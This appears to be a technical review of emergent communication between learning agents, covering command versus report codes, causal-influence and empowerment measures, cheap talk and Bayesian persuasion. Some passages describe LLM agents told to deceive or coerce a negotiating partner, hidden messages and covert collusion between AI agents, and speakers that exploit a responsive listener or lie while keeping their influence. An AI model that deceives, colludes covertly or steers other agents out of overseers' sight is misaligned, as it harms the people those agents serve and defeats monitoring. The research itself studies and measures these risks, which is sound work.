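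Each command takes up 2.3 bits of the channel, but the listener learns less from a series of commands than that figure suggests. If the speaker always chooses routes by the same rule, the start and the target together determine every command. A listener that knows the rule and remembers the commands will know the target by the time it arrives, so it learns at most 6 bits from the whole series. The comparison also assumes that the target stays put and that the speaker can see everything that matters. If the target moves, the speaker has to send new reports. If the listener can see obstacles that the speaker can't, a report may work better, because a commanded move could run the listener into a wall.

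The two codes also divide the learning differently. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations of position and target. Under a reporting code, the speaker learns 64 messages and the listener learns a good move for each of the 4,096 combinations. Under a commanding code, the speaker learns which command to send for each combination and the listener learns only five responses. The total amount to learn is about the same, but the commanding code probably has an advantage early in training. Once the listener tends to move up after one symbol, the speaker can use that symbol immediately, whereas a report of the target helps only after the listener has learned to combine it with its own position.

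A wider channel would remove the pressure from bandwidth, but it can be harder to learn. Hill, Koh En Wei and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, trained pairs of agents to occupy two different goal cells on a grid while exchanging messages with no fixed meaning. The agents learned the task only when each message was a single symbol with two or three possible values. With every larger alphabet or longer message they tried, the success rate stayed at or below 1%. They had limited computing power, and other researchers have trained agents successfully with much longer messages.

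### When reports are enough

An older result from planning theory seems to point in the opposite direction. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Optimizing Information Exchange in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, presented the Dec-POMDP-Com model in 2003 to study agents for which exchanging information has a cost. Their follow-up, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, contains a theorem about which messages such agents should send. Let $\Sigma$ be any set of messages and $\Omega$ the set of the agents' possible observations. Write $V^*_\Sigma$ for the expected return of the best possible policies when the agents can send the messages in $\Sigma$. Then

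$$V^*_{\Sigma} \le V^*_{\Omega}$$

No other set of messages, including a set of instructions, allows better teamwork than the agents' own observations. The theorem has four conditions:

- The agents share a single reward function.
- Their observations, taken together, reveal the full state of the world.
- When they communicate, each agent sends its message to the other.
- All messages cost the same, apart from silence, which is free.

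The proof is that after exchanging observations, both agents know the full state, so a further message would add no information. Sending less than the full observation would not reduce the penalty for communicating, because every message carries the same penalty. By the same reasoning, an agent that communicates needs to send only its latest observation.

The theorem fails if some messages carry a smaller penalty than others. A robot may then do better by sending one of its coordinates instead of two, or just its distance from an agreed place. The theorem also fails if the channel is too narrow to carry some messages. With only five symbols, one message cannot distinguish all 64 cells, so the theorem does not apply to the grid with that channel. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* mentions that, instead of observations, agents could send instructions, which it defines as constraints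 on what the receiver does next, but it leaves them for future work.

Even when the conditions hold, the inequality allows commands to do as well as reports. A speaker that sees the full state can get the best possible return by sending the listener the best action for it to take. The theorem also compares the best policies for each set of messages, and training may not find them. For a designer, the theorem means that restricting messages to observations does not reduce performance if the agents share a goal, the channel is wide and the listener is capable.

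### What learned messages carry

Researchers have looked for descriptions in learned codes more often than for commands. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, argue that the field treats meaning as a mapping from symbols to things and neglects how messages influence action. They illustrate the shift from coordination to information with a word count. Lewis's *Convention* contains "coordination" 138 times and "information" 11 times, while Skyrms's 2010 book on signals contains "coordination" 7 times and "information" 358 times.

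The clearest measurements of how much a message carries come from Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*. In their first game, the speaker sees a random 8-bit number and the listener sees its last $k$ bits. The speaker sends one of 1,024 symbols, and the listener has to output all 8 bits. The channel is wide enough for the whole number, but the listener lacks only $8-k$ bits. The researchers measured the entropy of the messages,

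$$H(m) = -\sum_m p(m) \log_2 p(m)$$

which here equals the number of bits that the messages carry about the speaker's number. In pairs that solved the task, the entropy stayed close to the minimum of $8-k$, and it rose with each additional bit that the listener could not see. This held for three different training methods. When the entropy started out too high, it fell during training. The speakers had thus learned to leave out what the listener already knew.

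The exception was when the listener saw the whole number. The messages still carried a good deal of information, but shuffling them did not affect performance, so the listener was ignoring them. Because the listener didn't respond to the messages, nothing pushed the speaker towards shorter content.

In the second game, the speaker sees a picture of two handwritten digits and the listener sees only the message. The listener has to name the picture's class, and the researchers varied the number of classes from 2 to 100. The messages carried little more information than naming the class requires, which is 1 bit when there are two classes. Kharitonov and colleagues conclude that the speaker tended to classify the picture itself and send the answer, rather than send a description for the listener to classify.

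This is close to a command, since the speaker works out the answer and the listener outputs it. But pressure towards short messages favours commands only when the right action takes fewer bits to name than the facts that determine it. On the 8 by 8 grid, that is true at each step but not over a long trip. In the number game, the shortest useful message is a report of the missing bits, and in the XOR task both codes take 1 bit.

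In other experiments, the task calls for commands. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, gave agents private goals that could require a different agent to do something, such as going to a particular landmark. The agents shared their rewards and developed a vocabulary with symbols for agents, landmarks and actions, including one that the researchers labelled GOTO. A message could mean "red agent, go to the blue landmark". This looks more like a command than anything in the number game, but the speaker's private information was already an instruction for someone else, so the speaker had little else to communicate. The listener also still chose its own route. When the agents had no channel for symbols, they learned to point and to guide one another by moving.

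Robots that know little about each other's situation develop different signals. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) used simulated evolution to train pairs of robots to find a patch of food they could detect only when on top of it. Each robot could switch a signal on or off, and its partner could sense the direction it came from. Selection depended only on how long the two robots spent on the food. Neither robot saw its partner's surroundings, so neither could have worked out which way the other should turn.

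Three separate runs produced three solutions with nearly the same score:

| Run | How the robots used the signal | Share of time on the food | With the signal switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost only while on the food | 0.588 | 0.460 |
| 2 | Never | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| 3 | Almost always while away from the food | 0.600 | 0.103 |

The signal in run 1 could mean "food here" or "come here", like the messages in Lewis's game. In one further run, the robots had a compass that pointed to the food. They stopped signalling and spent 92.8% of their time on the food. One run is weak evidence, but it agrees with the number game's result that agents have no use for the channel, for reports or commands, when they already have the information they need.

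Agents can also send plans. Hill and colleagues compared their learned one-bit messages with a system in which each agent simulates its own next three steps and sends its teammate a compressed version. On a 15 by 15 grid, agents that sent plans reached both goals in 96.5% of episodes, compared with 12.2% for the one-bit messages and none without communication. The experiment shows that the whole system works much better, but not that plans make better messages than observations. The paper's title contrasts plans with percepts, but the agents didn't simply exchange observations in any of the conditions. The plan messages could also carry 24 bits instead of one, and an additional network produced them. A plan leaves the teammate to adapt, but it can still steer a teammate that gives way, as in the choice between ballet and football.

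### Where action tables fall short

Researchers often work out what a symbol means by counting how often the listener takes each action after receiving it. Patel and colleagues did this for the navigator and the oracle. The navigator had to find coloured objects in a given order, and only it knew which colour came next. Its messages to the oracle indicated the colour, and the oracle's replies helped it find the object. With three objects per episode, the navigator found 26% of them on its own and 70% with the oracle's help, which matched a single agent that had the map. The oracle's replies fell into three groups.

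| Oracle's reply | Usual position of the object | Forward | Left | Right | Declares object found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Behind or out of view | 43.9% | 24.7% | 30.6% | 0.8% |
| B | Close, in front | 52.2% | 28.7% | 18.8% | 0.3% |
| C | Farther ahead | 63.4% | 18.9% | 17.7% | 0.0% |

Reply C could mean "the object is far ahead" or "go forward". The action frequencies fit both readings. So does the other main finding, that a classifier could predict the reply from the object's relative position about 89% of the time. When the right action depends on the object's position, any useful message will be associated with both the position and the action.

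The frequencies also show little about how strongly the navigator depends on the replies. If the three replies were equally common, each would carry only about 0.03 bits of information about the next action. This doesn't rule out commands, because a reply could still determine the action in combination with what the navigator sees, as a report does in the XOR task. Pooling all situations hides such combinations. Patel and colleagues could replace the oracle's replies with random ones without affecting performance when the object was in view. When they placed a wrong object in the scene and left the oracle's map unchanged, the share of objects found dropped to 29%. They concluded that the navigator relied on the oracle only until it could see the object itself, which the action table does not show.

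An agent can act differently after different messages even if the messages don't influence its actions. In one experiment by Hill and colleagues, both agents could see the whole grid. One agent moved up 13.54% of the time after receiving a 0 and only 4.53% of the time after receiving a 1. Yet when the researchers replaced every message with a 0, the success rate fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%. Since both agents saw the same goals, the goals' positions could have influenced the message and the move separately.

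Even when a listener always responds to a message with the same action, the message could be either a command or a report. Unger and Bruni (2020), in *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, used a task called GoToObj, in which the listener has to reach an object on an 8 by 8 grid. The speaker sees the whole grid, while the listener sees only its own cell and the one in front of it. When the speaker sent a message at every step, the listener always turned right after the most common message and always moved forward after the next two. But each message also went with particular positions of the object relative to the listener, so the most common one could mean "turn right" or "the object is to your right". Both meanings would lead to the same action, because the listener saw too little for its own observations to make a difference.

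The messages were also far more varied than commands would need to be. The speaker used 495 different messages, and the most common made up only 11.67% of the total, so they carried more than 3 bits on average. None of them made the listener turn left, so a command only had to distinguish turning right from moving forward, which takes at most 1 bit. The extra bits may have given the listener more information about the object's position, or many of the messages may have been synonyms.

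Unger and Bruni also trained agents with one message per episode of up to 64 steps. After the most common message, the listener moved forward 78% of the time and turned left 22% of the time. It always moved forward when the way was clear and always turned left when it faced a wall, so the split did not reflect a weak preference for going forward. The message had set off a fixed routine of searching along the walls, which the listener carried out using its own observations.

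## How can one tell whether a message is steering the listener?

Action tables can't show whether messages cause the actions that follow them, so researchers change the message and keep everything else the listener receives the same. This shows how much the message influences the listener, but a helpful report can have as much influence as an order. Recognising a command therefore takes further tests.

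### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. A speaker shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. A listener shows positive listening if at least one message makes it behave differently than it would if that message were replaced with a blank. A speaker has power over a listener only to the extent that the listener shows positive listening. Both definitions are loose, and most agents with a channel meet them to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how strongly they meet them.

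Most of the measures then in use captured signalling, such as speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. An exception was instantaneous coordination, the mutual information between the speaker's message and the listener's next action, pooled over all situations. But pooling can hide listening, as it does with reports in the XOR task, where the listener takes each action equally often after each message and the measured coordination is therefore zero.

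### Changing only the message

To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC). The experimenter takes one situation, keeps the listener's observation as it is, feeds the listener each possible message in turn, and records the probability of every action. The experimenter then repeats this for $T$ situations and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{CIC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{m}\sum_{a} p_i(a,m)\,\log\frac{p_i(a,m)}{p_i(a)\,p_i(m)}$$

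Here $p_i(m)$ is the probability that the speaker sends $m$ in situation $i$. Multiplying it by the listener's probability of taking action $a$ after $m$ gives $p_i(a,m)$, and summing that over messages gives $p_i(a)$. The inner sums are the mutual information between message and action within a single situation, which instantaneous coordination does not measure.

Suppose the speaker sends two messages equally often, and the listener goes left 90% of the time after the first and 10% of the time after the second. The influence is 0.53 bits. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, it falls to 0.03 bits. Anything else that affects the action must stay fixed during the test, including any memory the listener has.

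### Messages that predict actions without affecting them

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on pairs of agents that played simple payoff games. Both agents saw the payoffs, each sent one message, and then they moved at the same time. Each agent had its own payoffs, so their interests only partly aligned. The agents did not learn to communicate when the payoffs were the same in every round. They seemed to start communicating when the experimenters drew new payoffs each round, and in one example an agent's messages clearly indicated its next move.

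The messages had almost no effect on the other agent. The formula gives a CIC of 0 when messages have no effect, but the published values start at the natural logarithm of the number of messages, so only the excess over that floor matters. In games with two moves per player, the average CIC was 1.408 and the floor was 1.386. With eight moves, both were 2.303.

The researchers then trained new pairs and replaced every message with a random one before it reached the listener. These messages could not have been useful, yet speaker consistency stayed about the same.

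| How the agents trained | Speaker consistency, 2 moves | 4 moves | 8 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| With random messages in place of the real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| With no training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| With separate networks for messages and moves | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows indicate that the correlation came from the network's design. Each agent used one network for both its moves and its messages. To choose good moves, the network learned to sort situations by the move they called for, and the message output reflected this sorting even when its own weights never changed. A separate predictor that saw the payoffs could guess the opponent's move about as well without the message as with it, so the messages were also largely redundant.

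Switching the channel off after training is a less reliable test than causal influence of communication (CIC). Neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so a listener that has never received a blank message may perform badly even if the real messages contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend training a second set of agents without a channel for comparison.

### Influence over several steps

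One-step CIC only covers the listener's next action. If a speaker reports a target once and the listener remembers it, most of the influence comes later. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the measure to cover all earlier messages. Let $x_t$ be everything the listener has seen, done and received up to step $t$, and let $x'_t$ be the same history without the messages. Then

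$$\mathrm{CIC}(x_t) \approx D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x_t)\,\|\,\bar{\pi}(\cdot|x'_t)\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy $\pi$ is the listener's actual policy. To get $\bar{\pi}$, the researchers run the same network with zeros in place of the messages and train its output to predict what the listener does. Since the network trains on these blanks, they are not unfamiliar inputs.

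This version can still underestimate influence, because the history without messages includes the listener's own past actions. Suppose a single early message makes the listener move left for ten steps. By the fifth step, the four earlier moves are enough to predict another move left, so the measured influence is small even though the message caused the whole walk.

A more direct test is to force a message on the listener and see where the listener goes. Eccles and colleagues did this in a game called Treasure Hunt, where treasure lies at the bottom of one of four tunnels. The speaker can find the treasure easily but can't reach it, and the listener can reach it but sees only a small area. After the agents had learned a code, the researchers let each episode run for 100 steps, then sent the listener the symbol that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel and repeated it at every step.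 In a typical pair, the listener reached that tunnel after 36.1 steps on average, compared with 100.6 when the speaker chose the messages. In the best pair, the times were 41.3 and 85.4. The forced symbol did not depend on where the treasure was, so the researchers could send the listener to whichever tunnel they chose.

### How far could the listener be steered?

CIC weights each message by how often the speaker sends it. If the speaker always sends the same message in a given situation, the formula gives zero for that situation, even if the listener would obey any other message at once. Transfer empowerment drops these weights. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, define it for two agents' actions. If the first agent's action is a message, it becomes

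$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\omega}\, I(m;a\,|\,s)$$

where $s$ is the state and $\omega$ is any rule for choosing messages, whether or not the speaker would ever use it. This is the largest amount of information that a speaker could push into the listener's actions. Engineers call the same quantity the capacity of a channel.

With two messages and two actions, the measures compare as follows.

| Listener | Speaker | Causal influence (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
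|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | Sends both messages equally often | 1 | 1 |
| Always obeys | Sends one message 90% of the time | 0.47 | 1 |
| Always obeys | Sends only one message | 0 | 1 |
| Obeys 90% of the time | Sends both messages equally often | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Ignores messages | Sends both messages equally often | 0 | 0 |

Causal influence measures how much the speaker is steering the listener, and empowerment measures how much the speaker could. The third row is the dangerous case because a speaker with new goals could take full control, yet an audit of current influence alone would detect no steering.

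Van der Heiden and colleagues used empowerment to make listeners more responsive. They argue that rewarding actual influence forces agents to keep varying their behaviour, since an agent that always does the same thing has no measurable influence. Rewarding empowerment instead lets agents settle on a good policy, as long as they would still react to a change.

In the speaker-listener task with six landmarks, five symbols, and six obstacles that only the speaker could see, listeners with the empowerment reward reached the target in 61.1% of episodes and hit obstacles in 31.1%. The figures were 40.5% and 49.4% with the standard critic-based method, and 31.5% and 51.2% with a reward for actual influence. In the easy version with three landmarks, the empowerment reward made almost no difference. Empowerment does not measure whether the listener's reactions are good, and the method relies on the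 task reward to select useful ones. If the speaker's goals later change, the listener remains just as responsive.

### Telling commands from reports

In the XOR task, reports and commands have the same causal influence, so high influence is not evidence of a command. Other quantities distinguish the two codes ($c$ is the listener's own bit).

| Quantity | Reporting code | Commanding code |
|---|---|---|
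| Information about the speaker's bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information about the action, with $c$ left out | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment of a speaker that sees $c$ | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Empowerment of a speaker that doesn't see $c$ | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The action when $c$ changes and the message doesn't | Reverses | Stays the same |

The second row is instantaneous coordination, which detects only influence that works the same way whatever the listener sees. This limitation makes it a weak test of listening but useful for detecting steering.

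Information theory has terms for this difference. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) describes a framework that splits what two sources reveal about a target. Information is unique if only one source provides it, redundant if either source can provide it, and synergistic if it requires both. If the action is the target and the message and $c$ are the sources, a command's information is unique to the message, while a report's is synergistic.

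Outside such small examples, these measures need more care. A message and an action can go together because they have a common cause, which would make a report look like a command. An experimenter can rule this out by sending the listener messages at random, independently of what it observes. For an observation $o$, it then always holds that

$$I(m;a) \le I(m;a\,|\,o)$$

The right-hand side is the message's full influence on the action, and the left-hand side is the part that can be detected without knowing what the listener saw. If the two sides are equal, the listener's observations make no difference to how it responds to the message. If the left-hand side is near zero, the listener's response to the message depends heavily on its observations.

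Most messages will fall between pure reports and pure commands. On the 8 by 8 grid, a report that the target is in the top left corner only leads to moves up or left, so it carries some information about the action wherever the listener is. A report of a target near the centre carries much less.

The most direct test of control is to freeze the listener's policy and train a new speaker to bring about a different action. The experimenter counts how often the speaker succeeds with and without access to the listener's observations. If it does equally well without access, the listener is probably following commands, but if it succeeds only with access, the listener is still using its own observations.

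Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, made a similar comparison with language models that negotiated a meeting time for two users. They told one agent to negotiate fairly in some runs and to get its preferred time through persuasion, deception or coercion in others. Telling the agent to deceive raised its average score by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. With persuasion and coercion, more negotiations ended without a deal, which cancelled most of the gains. Changing the agent's goal revealed how much it could gain at the other's expense, which a measure of influence alone would not have shown.

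### Newer tests

Several papers from 2026 use more careful comparisons to find which part of a message has the effect. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) studied language models that send each other internal vectors instead of text. They compared four conditions: the sender's real message, a message the sender produced for a different problem, a message the receiver produced for itself, and no message. The message for a different problem is a better control than no message because it has the form the receiver expects.

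In one test on competition mathematics, the real messages raised a small model's accuracy by 15.00 percentage points. Messages about other problems raised it by 8.33 points, so the relevant content accounted for only 6.67. On school arithmetic, the real messages lowered the same model's accuracy by 1.00 point. This was the net effect of a 6.17-point loss, which irrelevant messages also caused, and a 5.17-point gain from the relevant content. The researchers also found that a message could change the receiver's predictions a great deal without improving its answers, so a measure of influence can't show whether the listener benefits. When agents have different rewards, an experimenter could calculate the gain from the content separately for each agent to see who benefits from the steering.

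*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) intervenes a step earlier, changing a fact that only the sender sees while keeping the receiver's own input the same. If the answer changes to match, the information must have passed between the agents. This tests signalling and listening together, but it doesn't distinguish reports from commands. In the XOR task, changing the speaker's bit reverses the action under both codes.

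A listener may also respond to who sent a message, regardless of its content. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the effect of the sender from that of the content by replaying each decision with seven versions of the current message. Some versions keep the text but attribute it to the other agent, and others use unrelated text or no message. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) compares the listener's response with that of an outsider in the same position to test whether the response depends on an understanding that only the two partners share.

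*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) introduces semantic transfer entropy, a measure for ordinary conversation that uses a language model to estimate how much one participant's words influence another's. The method compares the model's results with and without attention to selected text, so it works on existing transcripts. But someone who only has a transcript can't change what a participant heard, and two people may say related things because they both know the same facts.

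### Paying speakers for influence

A measure of influence can also serve as a reward. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested this with groups of five agents in two apple-collecting games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river instead of harvesting. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many. Each agent earns reward for its own apples, so it has an incentive to leave the cleaning or the restraint to others.

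At each step, every agent sent a symbol that all the others received at the next step. The agents learned to move using only the reward from the game, but their messages earned

$$r = \alpha e + \beta c, \qquad c = \sum_{j} D_{KL}\big(p(a_j|m,s_j)\,\|\,p(a_j|s_j)\big)$$

where $e$ is the reward from the game and $c$ is the influence reward. For each other agent $j$, the influence reward compares the probabilities of its actions after the message $m$ with their average over the messages that the speaker could have sent. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two rewards.

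Agents with the influence reward learned faster than agents whose messages were rewarded only through the game, and they collected more apples as a group for most of training. In Cleanup, the best results came with $\alpha = 0$, when messages were rewarded only for influence. Influence was rare, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of steps. Across 100 training configurations, agents that were influenced more often tended to earn more individual reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

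Jaques and colleagues conclude that messages must be useful to have influence. A listener can ignore messages, and since it learns its actions from the game reward alone, it should change them only when a message helps it get more reward. The correlations fit this argument but don't establish it, because some configurations could have helped agents learn better overall, producing both better listening and higher rewards. Jaques and colleagues also limit the claim to agents that meet repeatedly, where a speaker that lies would lose its influence over time. This may not hold if the agents meet only once.

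The argument is weakest when the listener can't tell useful messages from harmful ones. Suppose the listener gets a reward of 1 for following a true message, -1 for following a false one, and 0 for ignoring a message. If it can't tell them apart, it does best to follow every message as long as more than half are true. The speaker can therefore lie almost half the time without losing any influence, and each lie earns as much influence reward as a true message. The listener's training limits how often the speaker can lie, but it doesn't make every influential message useful. Smith and colleagues likewise describe deception as depending on being able to identify what the target can't verify. And if the listener has stopped learning, as in the forced-message test in Treasure Hunt, the speaker may keep its influence even if it always lies.

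*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that agents rewarded for influencing others receive the reward whether or not the influence helps anyone. It instead rewards agents for control over their own future states. Rewards for influence remain in use, and *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on them by concentrating several agents' influence on key parts of the environment.

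Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener doesn't always lead to communication, even when the agents share a goal. Eccles and colleagues tested this reward in a task where each agent saw a handwritten digit and the listener had to give the sum. The agents didn't learn to communicate in any of 50 runs, the same result as without the extra reward. Eccles and colleagues explain that the most influential message for a given listener doesn't depend on the speaker's digit, so the reward doesn't train the speaker to send different messages for different digits.

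They had more success with two other training incentives. A signalling bias rewards the speaker for sending different messages in different situations, and a listening bias rewards the listener for acting differently when it receives messages than it would without them.

| Training incentive | Successful runs, adding digits | Successful runs, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Signalling bias | 98% | 84% |
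| Listening bias | 88% | 64% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Neither agent has a reason to use the channel until the other does, and the biases solve this problem. But the listening bias rewards any response to messages, and Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most ways of responding hurt performance on the task at first. The agents in these experiments shared all their rewards, so the speaker had no reason to exploit a responsive listener. Eccles and colleagues warn that if the agents' interests conflict, both biases could make an agent easier to exploit through the channel.

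## When will a listener with its own interests obey?

Economists have studied since the 1980s when a self-interested listener benefits from following a speaker's messages. In their models, the limits on steering depend on whether the speaker can commit to a rule for choosing its messages. If it cannot, a conflict of interest makes the messages vaguer. A speaker that can commit can recommend actions outright, but only those that leave the listener no worse off on average.

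### Cheap talk with a biased speaker

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk between agents with different goals. In its best-known version, the speaker sees a number $\theta$, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and sends a message. The listener sees only the message and chooses an action $y$. The listener loses $(y-\theta)^2$ and the speaker loses $(y-\theta-b)^2$, so the listener wants the action to equal $\theta$, while the speaker wants it to equal $\theta+b$, where $b$ is the speaker's bias.

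A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither agent gains by changing only its own. Honest reporting to a listener that believes every report is not an equilibrium, because the speaker would do better to report $\theta + b$. The listener would then have to correct for the exaggeration. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the speaker divides the range into intervals and, in effect, reveals only which interval contains $\theta$.

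The simplest informative code has two intervals that meet at a cut-off $x$. The listener responds with the midpoint of the interval, which is $x/2$ or $(1+x)/2$. A speaker that sees exactly $x$ must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred action, $x+b$, has to lie halfway between the two responses. This gives $x = 1/2 - 2b$. With a bias of 0.1, the "low" message covers numbers up to 0.3 and the "high" message covers the rest. When there are more intervals, the same condition makes each one $4b$ longer than the one below it. Over $N$ intervals the extra lengths add up to $2bN(N-1)$, and they have to fit into a range of length 1, so

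$$2bN(N-1) < 1$$

| Bias $b$ | Most intervals possible | Cut-offs | Listener's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Anywhere | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

This condition does not include the number of available symbols. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) concludes that a wide channel between agents with conflicting rewards has capacity they cannot use in equilibrium.

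With one interval, the messages carry no information. Economists call this babbling, and it is an equilibrium at any bias, including zero, because neither agent gains by using the channel while the other does not. A training run that ends with an unused channel may therefore have converged to a poor equilibrium. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a fully revealing equilibrium also exists when the agents' interests coincide, but when their interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium gives both agents the same payoffs as babbling.

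Phrasing the messages as commands does not help the speaker here. With a bias of 0.1, "the number is below 0.3" and "take action 0.15" have the same effect, because the listener infers what the speaker saw from either message and acts on that. A speaker that sees 0.2 prefers the action 0.3, but it can only get the listener to take 0.15 or 0.65.

### Do learning agents stay within these limits?

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two Q-learning programs play a version of the game with six possible numbers, spaced 0.2 apart, and eleven actions. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. In this version, an honest code is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, because reporting the next number up would overshoot. Babbling is the only equilibrium above 0.3.

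Most pairs reached an equilibrium, and their messages carried less information as the bias grew. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. At lower biases, they fell further short of the most informative equilibrium. They used the fully honest code only when the bias was almost zero, although it remained an equilibrium up to 0.1. Giving the speaker nine messages instead of six slowed learning but changed little else, which fits the prediction that channel size does not matter once there are enough symbols.

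Calvano and colleagues got a different result with a biased speaker and a listener that always knows the speaker's current policy. They proved that, above a small threshold of bias, none of the Crawford-Sobel equilibria is stable under the speaker's learning, so the code never settles. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the speaker lumped the highest numbers together and used an almost fully informative code for the rest. That part of the code kept shifting because the speaker learned to send, for each number, the message that had stood for a higher one, and the listener then lowered its estimate for that message. Eventually the speaker sent the message that had stood for the lowest number only at random, while exploring. The message then carried no information about the number, so the listener responded to it with an action near the middle of the range. The speaker then gained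 by sending it for middling numbers, and the cycle continued.

Both agents earned more from this shifting code than they would have in the best equilibrium. These simulations suggest that the Crawford-Sobel bound, which Garrido-Merchán describes as one that no architecture can exceed, applies only to codes that stay fixed. A shifting code can carry more information if the listener keeps up with it. Calvano and colleagues expect less communication when the listener adapts more slowly than the speaker, because the speaker would be exaggerating to a listener whose responses were out of date.

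### Committing to a rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) changes one assumption by making the speaker commit to a rule before seeing the state. The rule sets the probability of each message in each state, and the listener knows it.

In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, and with perfect evidence she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability 1/2, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60% of all defendants. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, no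 more often than if she had acquitted everyone.

The prosecutor cannot raise the conviction rate above 60%. The judge's estimate of the probability of guilt, averaged over all the messages she might receive, must equal the 30% she started with. She convicts only when her estimate is at least 50%, so half the conviction rate cannot exceed 30%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that the speaker can do just as well by only recommending actions. Any rule for sending messages can be reduced to recommendations by merging all the messages that lead the listener to the same action. That action was the listener's best choice after each of the original messages, so it is still the best choice when the listener knows only that the speaker would have sent one of them. They compare this to the revelation principle, which lets someone designing an institution such as an auction consider only schemes that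 ask people directly for their private information.

What remains is to make sure that the listener wants to follow the recommendations. Let $P(s)$ be the probability of state $s$, $\varphi(a|s)$ the probability that the speaker recommends action $a$ in that state, and $r^L$ the listener's reward. The obedience constraint is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\varphi(a|s)\,\big[r^L(s,a) - r^L(s,a')\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } a'$$

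Dividing the weights $P(s)\varphi(a|s)$ by the total probability of recommending $a$ gives the listener's beliefs about the state after it receives that recommendation. The constraint therefore requires that no other action has a higher expected reward than $a$ under these beliefs.

A recommendation that satisfies the obedience constraint determines the listener's action, as a command does, but the listener follows it because of what it reveals. If the listener knows that the speaker's rule has changed, a recommendation it used to follow may no longer be worth following. When the XOR listener kept obeying after the speaker's goals changed, it was applying a policy it had learned under the old rule, and the obedience constraint protects only a listener that knows the current rule.

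### The recommendation letters

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, test learning speakers on another standard example. A professor writes recommendation letters for students, one third of whom are strong and the rest weak. The professor knows which students are strong, but an employer sees only the letters. The employer gets 1 for hiring a strong student, -1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for hiring no one. The professor gets 1 for every student hired.

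If the letters carry no information, hiring a student is worth $1/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$ to the employer, so it hires no one and both get 0. If the letters are honest, the employer hires exactly the strong students, and both get 1/3 per student on average.

Now let the professor commit to recommending every strong student and a share $x$ of the weak ones. The obedience constraint for the recommendation to hire is

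$$\frac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \frac{2}{3}\,x\cdot(-1) \ge 0$$

which holds as long as $x \le 1/2$. The constraint for the recommendation to reject always holds, because the professor never rejects a strong student. While the employer obeys, the professor gets $1/3 + 2x/3$ and the employer gets $1/3 - 2x/3$.

| Share of weak students recommended | Chance that a recommended student is strong | Does the employer obey? | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff |
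|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 | Yes | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes, but is indifferent | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 2/5 | No | 0 | 0 |
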